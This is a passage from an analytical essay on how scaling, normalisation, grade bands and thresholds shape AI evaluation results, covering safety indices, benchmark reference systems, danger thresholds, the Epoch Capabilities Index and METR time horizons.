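A defender of normalisation can reply that every composite needs some convention, and that a fixed, public one does little harm. Chojecki himself advises builders to publish both limits, keep them unchanged while a leaderboard is running and always show the raw results. A weak newcomer like model E then cannot change anyone else's score, and readers who dislike the limits can recalculate with their own. This is a good answer to the complaint that normalisation is unstable or hidden. It does not justify the rates of exchange the limits imply, but it lets people see them and object.

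What to hold fixed when normalising depends on the comparison. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests models with and without jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In both conditions, it divides the model's rate of harmful answers by a reference system's rate without jailbreaks. Suppose jailbreaks raise the model's rate from 2% to 10% and the reference's from 1% to 5%. The fixed divisor gives the model scores of 2 and 10, whereas a separate divisor for each condition would give 2 both times and hide the effect of the jailbreaks.

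Aggregate scores are harder to compare when the references change during a project. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection compared versions of its model by rescaling each benchmark so that a lower reference model scored 0 and a stronger one scored 1, without capping results outside that range. It then averaged the benchmarks within each category and averaged the categories. During development, it replaced the upper reference with stronger models. The report cautions that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

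Suppose the references on one benchmark score 40 and 60, and Reflection's model scores 58. The normalised result is 18/20 = 0.9. If a stronger reference scores 80, the result falls to 18/40 = 0.45, although the model has not changed. Each further point on that benchmark then adds half as much to the normalised result as before. If the new reference is no better on the other benchmarks, a point on those still adds as much as it did, so progress on the benchmark where the competition has improved most now counts for relatively less in the aggregate. This could affect the model itself, because Reflection used the aggregate as a target for improvement.

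The reference scores also have statistical error, but Reflection's confidence intervals treat them as exact, as the report acknowledges. This can matter a lot when the two references are close. If they score 70 and 74 and each could be off by one point, the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 6, so the value of a raw point after normalisation could vary threefold.

### Weights inside weights

Many composite scores have several layers, and a component's final weight is its own weight multiplied by the weights of all the groups that contain it. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, with scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. If one criterion made up half of a group, the group a fifth of a dimension, and the dimension a quarter of the total, the criterion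 would count for 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the total.

Equal weights at every level can therefore give individual headings very unequal shares of the total. SaferAI discusses its results on risk governance under six headings, including audit and board oversight, but its results on risk analysis under only two, one of which is setting a risk tolerance (the maximum risk a company will accept). Suppose, for illustration, that the four dimensions had equal weights and so did the headings within each. Audit would count for 1/4 × 1/6 = 4.2% of the total, and setting a risk tolerance would count for 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5%, three times as much, simply because governance has more headings. If all 13 headings counted equally instead, governance would make up 46% of the total.

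SaferAI measures companies against full marks, but it also reports a peer ceiling, which is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. The last column divides each median by the peer ceiling to show how a different reference would change the results.

| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling | Median as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 27% |
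| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 39% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 44% |

Governance is the second-strongest dimension when scores are measured against full marks, but the weakest when they are measured against the peer ceiling. Risk analysis moves the other way, from second-weakest to strongest. Both references are reasonable. Full marks represent practices that SaferAI adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, while the peer ceiling represents what at least one AI company has already promised. But normalising by the peer ceilings would make each raw point on risk analysis count 75/39, or about 1.9 times, as much as a point on governance, even if the published weights were equal.

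## What happens when grade boundaries or danger thresholds move?

A weighted total is a continuous number, but readers usually see a letter grade, a colour or a report that a model has crossed a threshold. Cutting a score into bands hides differences within a band and magnifies differences across a boundary. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 AI Safety Index gave both Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31) a C+, despite a gap of 0.36. It gave DeepSeek (1.02) a D and Alibaba Cloud (0.98) a D−, though they were only 0.04 apart.

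Grade bands distort changes over time in the same way. By summer 2026, OpenAI's score had fallen by 0.03 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score had fallen by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade was still a C. The new scorecard has a downward arrow for OpenAI and none for Google DeepMind.

### From letters to numbers and back

The summer 2026 index covers nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven reviewers read the evidence on 37 indicators, and each gives the companies letter grades in the domains that match their expertise. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters within a domain.

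The Future of Life Institute then turns the letters into numbers, with A, B, C, D and F worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Pluses and minuses fall in between, so an A− is worth 3.7 and a B+ 3.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, averages the six domain scores with equal weight, and turns the result back into a letter.

The last step, converting a score to a letter, needs a rule for scores that fall between two letters. The overall grades in the summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index all fit rounding down, where a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. Rounding to the nearest letter would be just as natural.

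| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine grades would rise if scores were rounded to the nearest letter. Press coverage relied on the letters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* stressed that no company earned above a C+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. With rounding, Anthropic would have a B− and only Mistral would fail. The Future of Life Institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard and a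 C+ in the text for the same score of 2.28. The C+ may be a slip, but rounding to the nearest letter would also give a C+.

Small differences of opinion among reviewers can also move a company across a boundary. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but if five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising a grade from C to C+ in one domain would add 0.3/5/6 = 0.01 to the overall score. Two such changes would have returned OpenAI to a C+. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators, so a fall of 0.03 is weak evidence that OpenAI's conduct became worse.

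### Do the letter values matter?

Under the institute's values, an A and an F average the same as two Cs because every step between whole letters is equal. Raising the value of an A broke that tie in favour of the A and F, but widening the gap at the bottom of the scale can break it in favour of the two Cs. If the step from D to F counted double, the letters would be worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, so the A and F would average 2.5 and the two Cs would average 3.

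Revaluing the domain grades can't reorder the companies in the index. Anthropic's six grades, from best to worst, are B+, B, B−, B−, C+ and D+, while OpenAI's are B−, C+, C+, C, C and D+. Anthropic's grade is at least as good in every position, so its average is at least as high under any values that give a better letter a higher number. The same is true of every other company and the one ranked just below it.

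The resulting list differs from the published ranking only in putting Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai. The two have the same letters in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the better one in governance (D− against F), yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher. Z.ai must be ahead in at least one domain by an amount too small to change the letter. The test misses such differences because it uses the published domain grades. Changing the values of the reviewers' own letters could also change the domain scores, and nobody outside the institute can check by how much.

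There is a good case for the convention. American readers know the grade-point system from school, and the values are public. Reviewers who know the values can choose letters to match, so that a B already means "3 out of 4" and averaging requires less of an assumption. A rule that used only the order of the letters, such as taking the median, would ignore how far the best and worst grades lie from the middle. But the convention supports the ranking better than it supports comparisons of the gaps between companies, such as the claim that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) is larger than OpenAI's over Google DeepMind (0.27).

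### Multiplying ratings

Risk managers often rate a hazard's likelihood and severity in bands and look up the combination in a grid called a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these matrices can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Suppose likelihood is rated high above 10% and severity is rated high above 100 deaths. A hazard with an 11% chance of killing 110 people (about 12 expected deaths) is high on both, while a hazard with a 9% chance of killing 10,000 (900 expected deaths) is high only on severity. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the more severe hazards are also less likely, as is often the case with catastrophes.

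Some schemes multiply the ratings instead of looking them up. SaferAI's 2025 assessment of developers' frameworks quotes one such score from the chipmaker Nvidia. It runs from 1 to 64, the range produced by multiplying three ratings from 1 to 4. Suppose one hazard has ratings of 4, 1 and 1 and another has 3, 2 and 1. The products are 4 and 6, so the second looks worse. But if the levels only show order, the top one could just as well be worth 9 instead of 4. The products would then be 9 and 6, and the first hazard would look worse.

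Multiplying the ratings makes sense if a 4 stands for four times as much as a 1. But severity bands often go up by factors, for example from tens of deaths to hundreds to thousands. If each level on all three ratings stands for ten times the level below, the right calculation is to add the levels. Both hazards then total 6, so they are equally bad. Three reasonable readings of the same ratings therefore lead to three different conclusions.

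The range from 1 to 64 also suggests more precision than the score has. Three ratings from 1 to 4 produce only 16 different products, with none between 48 and 64, so lowering one rating from 4 to 3 can cut a hazard's score from 64 to 48. A company may accept this if it wants a quick way to decide which hazards to examine first. A fixed limit on the product is harder to defend, because a hazard with the worst possible severity scores only 4 out of 64 if its other two ratings are 1.

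### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a chatbot mostly by comparing it with a reference system built from openly available models. Evaluators divide the chatbot's violation rate, the percentage of its responses that break the benchmark's rules, by the reference system's rate. The chatbot is "Poor" if its rate is more than 3 times the reference's, "Fair" at 1.5 to 3 times, "Good" at 0.5 to 1.5 times, and "Very Good" below 0.5 times. The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1% violating responses.

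Relative grades stay the same if every system's violation rate, including the reference's, is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a chatbot violates the rules in 1.2% of responses and the reference in 1%. The ratio is 1.2, so the grade is "Good". If a stricter automatic judge doubles both rates, the ratio and the grade don't change. But "Excellent" depends on the absolute rate, so a chatbot that goes from 0.08% to 0.16% loses that grade. Relative grades can also change when a new judge or set of prompts raises some systems' rates more than others', which usually happens when a test becomes harder.

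A new reference system can change every relative grade at once. If MLCommons replaced the reference with one that violates the rules in 0.5% of responses, the chatbot with a 1.2% violation rate would have a ratio of 2.4 and drop to "Fair", even though its answers hadn't changed. To keep the old standard, MLCommons would have to double the relative limits to 1, 3 and 6. It might prefer to leave the limits alone, because a "Good" chatbot ought to be about as safe as the best freely available systems, which keep getting safer. But then a chatbot's grade could fall from one year to the next because other systems became safer.

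### Yellow lines and red lines

Danger thresholds also divide a scale into bands, and crossing one is supposed to trigger action. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and a red line to mark what is intolerable. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone routinely, with monitoring. In the yellow zone they must strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone they must suspend development or deployment until they have reduced the risk.

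The laboratory tested 18 models in 2025 and placed none in a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. According to the report, safety scores for cyber offence gradually declined in newer models, but the zones cannot show this trend because every model was still in the green zone for that risk.

Zones assume only an ordinal scale. They are also roughly comparable across risks, since yellow calls for the same response whatever the risk. It is therefore reasonable to judge a model by its worst zone, but not to average its zones. If green counts as 1, yellow as 2 and red as 3, a model that is red on one of six risks and green on the rest averages 1.33. A model that is yellow on three and green on three averages 1.5 and looks more dangerous, although only the first would have to be suspended.

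When testers revise a test, they have to adjust its thresholds too. If only the unit changes, they can convert the thresholds with a formula, but if the questions are new, they need to run the same models on both versions. Suppose a test rates models green below 40 and yellow above it, and four models score 30, 38, 45 and 60. On a harder version, the same models score 12, 17, 22 and 35. The new threshold must fall between 17 and 22 to keep the same two models yellow. If it stayed at 40, all four would be green.

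The ranking of the models places the new threshold between 17 and 22 but doesn't determine where. Interpolating gives about 18.4, but that assumes equal steps on one version of the test correspond to equal steps on the other. More models with scores near the threshold would narrow the range, unless the two versions rank those models differently. In that case no new threshold can reproduce the old classifications, and the developer has to decide again what level of performance is worrying.

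### One threshold for all developers

Developers word their danger thresholds differently, so outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies hold their models to the same standard. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. They compare two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 crossed the company's own cyber threshold, which led to extra safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a hacking test but triggered no formal procedure, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

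**Cyberattacks.** The test is TLO, a simulated corporate network that an AI agent must attack in 32 steps. Under the lowest proposed cyber threshold, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once its model sometimes completes the whole attack with a fixed set-up and a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in none of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 in 2 and Mythos Preview in 6.

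This threshold depends very little on scale. Zero completions are zero in any unit, and splitting one of the 32 steps in two doesn't change which runs reach the end. A threshold on the average number of steps would have neither advantage. It would also fail to separate GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview, which both averaged 22 steps.

Establishing that a rate is above zero is difficult. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, to be above zero, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky run. But one lucky run is still enough, because the lower end is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. With 1 success in 10 runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.25%. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on the number of runs. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of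 crossing it in 10 runs and an 87% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues do require testers to fix the number of runs in advance, but every developer would also need to use the same number.

Ten runs also can't reliably separate models near the threshold. Opus 4.6 had no successes, but the 95% interval for its true success rate extends to 31%, above the 20% observed for GPT-5.5.

If testers build a new network, the threshold stays at zero, but zero on an easier network is a stricter standard. They would have to rerun models from both sides of the old threshold and adjust the network until it separated them again. A larger token budget also makes zero a stricter standard, because success rates rise with the budget and show no sign of levelling off.

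Anterola and colleagues also estimate, in dollars, the harm that AI adds for each type of attack. They multiply attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, which requires a ratio scale. With illustrative parameter values, a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. They compare this with the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage from a single incident in California's SB 53.

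Changing the currency doesn't affect the comparison if both figures are converted. The unit of time is a bigger problem because the estimate is per year and the limit is per incident. Expressed per day, the same harm is $186 million, which is below the limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion limit only as a rough reference. A proper conversion would need an estimate of how often a single incident exceeds $1 billion, which depends on the sizes of attacks and can't be found by dividing by 365.

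Revising an estimate, unlike changing a unit, should leave the limit where it is. All the dollar estimates of harm are proportional to an assumed $500 billion a year of existing cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a better survey halved that assumption, the estimated harm would halve too, but the limit should not change. Public access would be over the limit anywhere in the range, since even the lowest assumption gives $13.6 billion of harm. Whether access restricted to vetted users would be over the limit depends on the cybercrime figure used.

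For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold should look like but find too little evidence to set one. It might apply when a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, with the improvement concentrated in the physical and hands-on stages that currently stop most attackers. Doubling is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero. Probability has one, but scores for laboratory protocols may not, and the nearest existing evidence uses such scores. In Anthropic's trials, people who had help from Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just below a warning level of 2.

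Suppose the average marks were 59 with the model and 30 without it, a ratio of 1.97, which is just below the threshold of 2. If the examiners dropped a two-point question that everyone got right, the marks would fall to 57 and 28, and the ratio would rise to 2.04. The model would seem to have crossed the threshold although it helped exactly as much as before. The correct conversion lowers the mark needed to meet the threshold from 60 to 58, so the new threshold is 58/28 = 2.07, and the model is still below it. A group with a different average mark without the model would need a different threshold.

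The third common threshold, for automated AI research, is crossed when AI capabilities improve at least five times as fast as a fixed historical trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues derive this from the companies' own wording. OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's is twice the normal rate over a year. If "several" means three, both imply 12 months' worth of extra progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 and (2 − 1) × 12 = 12. However, a company that doubled its pace for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the common one.

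They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a latent ability score estimated from many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. For the historical trend they use an earlier pair of Anthropic models, which scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart. The rates are

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

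so progress was 2.66 times as fast as the trend, well short of 5.

The calculation suits an interval scale because subtracting the scores removes the arbitrary zero and dividing one rate by the other removes the unit. But it assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index. Both gaps are 16 points, so the result comes entirely from the difference between 134 and 357 days. If a point between 145 and 161 represented 1.88 times as much progress as one between 122 and 138, the ratio would reach 5. Anterola and colleagues note that scores on the index have risen along a remarkably straight line over time. That makes the trend convenient to extrapolate, but it doesn't show that the points are equal in any other sense.

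When Epoch adds benchmarks and re-estimates the index, the factor of 5 needs no conversion as long as the analyst recalculates both rates from the new edition. Mixing editions can produce a false alarm. If points in the new edition were half as large, the recent gain would appear as 32 points, and dividing its rate by the old trend of 16.4 would give 5.3. Anthropic computes its own version of the index from a different selection of benchmarks, so an analyst who took the trend from Epoch and the new model's score from Anthropic could make the same mistake even if neither index had been revised.

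## What happens when the task-difficulty scale changes?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the Epoch Capabilities Index from benchmark results that do not fully determine its scale, so mixing two editions of the index can produce a false alarm. The same problem affects every latent ability score.

The usual starting point for such scores is item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing. It places the ability θ of a test-taker and the difficulty b of a question on one common scale, and relates them by

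P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability θ equals difficulty b, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) explains that the theory assumes more ability always means a better chance of success and a single trait accounts for nearly all of the performance. Analysts see only the right and wrong answers, and look for the values of θ, b and a that fit them best.

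### Different numbers, same predictions

Suppose a model with an ability of 2 attempts a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. Its chance of success is σ(1.5 × 1) = 82%. Now multiply all abilities and difficulties by 10, add 100, and divide the discrimination by 10. The model's ability is 120, the difficulty is 110, and the chance is σ(0.15 × 10), which is still 82%. For any β and any positive α,

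(a/α)((αθ + β) − (αb + β)) = (a/α) × α(θ − b) = a(θ − b)

Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty score leaves the difference between them unchanged. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number also has no effect on the predictions if each question's discrimination is divided by that number. The original and rescaled versions give every model the same chance of answering each question correctly, so test results can't favour either one. Analysts have to choose the zero and the unit, for example by giving two anchors fixed values. They often base the scale on the test-takers. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) notes that ability estimates are on the scale of the population that supplied the data for the questions.

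There is even more freedom if the analyst may also change the shape of the curve. Let Θ = e^θ be the new ability and B = e^b the new difficulty. The formula becomes

P(success) = Θ^a / (Θ^a + B^a)

The model in the example now has an ability of 7.39 and the task a difficulty of 2.72, and the model's chance of success is still 82%. But equal steps on the old scale are now unequal. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) gives the general rule that relabelling a continuous trait and adjusting the response curves to match always produces an equivalent model.

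Latent ability is therefore an interval scale only if we require the logistic curve σ. That curve is simple and often fits well, which is a reason to prefer its scale. But the relabelled scale, with a different curve, would fit the test results equally well, and the two scales share only the order of the abilities.

Fixing the ends of the scale doesn't remove this freedom, because the numbers in between still depend on the method. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) proposes a trait scale with a true bottom, where the chance of success is 0 on every question, and a true top, where it is 1. One examinee in its data is at 0.600 when measured by the share of questions answered correctly, 0.391 on the proposed scale and 0.227 when ranked among the other examinees.

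### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its numbers

The method behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which treats each benchmark as one long question. It predicts that a model with capability C will score σ(a(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a. The method fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that took both of their benchmarks.

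The paper sets the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI calls this scale arbitrary and says it may revisit the two calibration points.

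GPT-5 is thus 66% ahead of GPT-4 on the paper's scale but only 19% ahead on the public index, where GPT-4 scores 125.8. We can't learn anything about the models from either percentage, or from the statement that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026, is 33% more capable than GPT-4. If Epoch had set both anchors 100 points lower, GPT-6 Astra would score 67 and GPT-4 would score 25.8, a lead of 160%.

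Rescaling affects claims about a change of pace less. The paper finds that the best available capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch's later post "AI capabilities progress has sped up" similarly reports growth about 90% faster. If the anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. The two rates become 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, and their ratio is still 1.95.

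A nonlinear rescaling can change that ratio substantially. Suppose the best capability starts at 1.00, rises by 0.35 a year for two years, and then rises by 0.69 a year for two more.

| Scale | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.70 | 3.08 | 2.0 |
| Square root of C | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| Logarithm of C | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1.12 | 1.1 |
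| e^C | 2.72 | 5.47 | 21.76 | 5.9 |

Each row could be paired with its own response curves so that all the rows predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The acceleration almost disappears on the logarithmic scale and is nearly sixfold on the exponential scale.

Epoch AI says the scale of its index is linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. One of these is the length of the tasks a model can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits task length with an exponential function of capability C, e^(3.69C − 4.58), which accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of task length. If capability rises at a constant rate, task length doubles at regular intervals, and the gain in hours grows every year. Steady progress in index points would therefore appear as an acceleration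 in hours.

| Claim | New unit or zero | Curved rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | survives | survives |
| GPT-5 should score above 50% on a certain benchmark | survives | survives |
| Progress is 1.95 times as fast as before | survives | fails |
| The index rises by 16 points a year | fails with a new unit | fails |
| GPT-6 Astra is 33% more capable than GPT-4 | fails | fails |

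The evidence for the acceleration is also statistically weak, for reasons unrelated to the scale. The paper's rule for detecting an acceleration requires a factor of 2, and the factor here is 1.95. In simulated histories without any acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Why splitting a benchmark matters

Splitting one benchmark into two effectively doubles its weight, as the paper acknowledges, because of how it fits the scores. The fit minimizes a sum to which every benchmark result contributes one squared gap, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or, like the knowledge test MMLU, about 16,000. If someone enters the same benchmark as two halves, its gap counts twice, so shrinking that gap lowers the sum more.

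Suppose a model scores 60% on one benchmark and 80% on another, and both have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Without the small penalty, the best fit predicts 70% on each, which corresponds to a capability of 0.85. If the second benchmark is entered as two halves with 80% each, the model's answers stay the same, but the best fit predicts 73.3% and the capability rises to 1.01. The difference of 0.16 equals about 4 index points, or about three and a half months of frontier progress at the paper's average rate of 0.55 units a year.

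Entering a benchmark twice would favour some developers. The paper's formula predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Entering that benchmark twice would tend to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's aggregate score and lower Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better, so entering it twice would have the opposite effect.

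The index also fails the test of independence from other models. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's value can shift when new results arrive for other models. Some of these shifts are predictable. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its estimates of their difficulty are probably somewhat too high. Those estimates should fall as better models arrive.

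### Human working time as a scale

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, avoids an arbitrary unit by measuring difficulty with a clock. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR times software engineers on its tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits the curve

ln(P/(1 − P)) = c − k × log₂ t

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. At 50% the left side is 0, so the horizon is t = 2^(c/k). This is the formula of item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of the inferred difficulty.

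Measuring task length in hours instead of minutes changes the fitted value of c for Claude Opus 4.5, but not its time horizon or predicted success rates. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. With t in minutes, these figures imply k = 0.405 and c = 3.31. Converting to hours lowers every log₂ t by log₂ 60, or 5.91, so c falls to 0.92 and k stays the same. The 50% horizon is then 2^(0.92/0.405) = 4.8 hours, the same as before. The predicted chance of completing a one-hour task is 71% in either unit.

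Task length is on a ratio scale, so one model's horizon can be twice as long as another's, but that does not make the first model twice as capable.

The 50% success threshold is another convention. If every model had the same slope k, moving from 50% to 80% would divide all horizons by the same number, just as a change of unit would. But METR's usual fit gives each model its own slope. For Opus 4.5, moving to 80% divides the horizon by almost 11, which is why The Decoder could report that its 50% horizon was the highest ever recorded while its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. A fit with one shared slope may be more trustworthy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that it predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures.

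### New tasks and new stopwatches

Changing the tasks has a much larger effect than changing the unit. METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and moved to different testing software.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
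| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The models in the table stay in the same order, but the ratios between their horizons change. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite, and 59 times as long on the new one. Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated pace of progress increased, with the doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131.

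METR had to run the models again, so this is not a rescaling. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new horizon is a slightly different quantity. It attributes little of the change to the software. With the new software, Opus 4.5's horizon on the old tasks was 270 minutes instead of 289, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 164 minutes instead of 122. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

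The human times are uncertain as well. METR usually has about four people attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no usable measurements. Measurements are scarcest at the difficulty the newest models have reached, as METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

How much this matters depends on the pattern of the errors. If the engineers were all half as fast as the people we want to compare models with, every human time and every horizon would be twice what it should be, but the ratios between models and the doubling time of the trend would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the proportional error grew with the length of the task. Suppose the recorded time is the true number of minutes raised to the power 1.1, so that a one-minute task is correct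 but an 8-hour task appears as 15 hours. All logarithms of time are then 10% too large, and progress would look faster than it is, with a true doubling time of 131 days appearing as 119 days.

Other horizons that use METR's method have the same dependence. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a set of mathematical programming problems, describes its horizons as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. The form of the curve mattered less there. When the study modelled success as decaying exponentially with human time, the ranking of the models stayed much the same and the horizons were of a similar order of magnitude.

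METR has also revised its estimates since January 2026. In March, it announced a correction in "Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results" that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, which is below its figure on the old suite. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Because the Mythos Preview figure is only a lower bound, it can't be used to calculate a ratio and gives little information about how far the model is ahead of earlier ones.

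### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t) that never decreases, and estimated its shape from the data. In their fuller version, a task's difficulty also includes one part shared with related tasks and one part specific to that task, so two 10-minute tasks need not be equally hard.

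The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a typical 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

The flat stretch also means that a small difference in ability can change a horizon a lot. This may help explain why the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, when the tasks changed. Both estimates lie within the flat stretch, so the drop may reflect only a modest change in how often the model succeeded.

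Nguyen and Fithian judged their curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. On point estimates, the curves beat the straight line on all 12 measures, and much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. This is good evidence that the line is wrong in that range, but it doesn't undermine the finding that horizons have grown rapidly, which the researchers do not dispute. METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the shape of the curve beyond that point is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for longer tasks.

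They also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, rescaled to fit METR's axis. This chart was almost identical to METR's published one, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. They suggest that METR's straight-line fit may in effect be estimating general ability, even though the axis is in minutes and hours. If so, the chart could still be a good guide to which models are more capable, and by how much on the ability scale, but readers should be careful about taking "4 minutes" literally.

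### Rubrics and human populations

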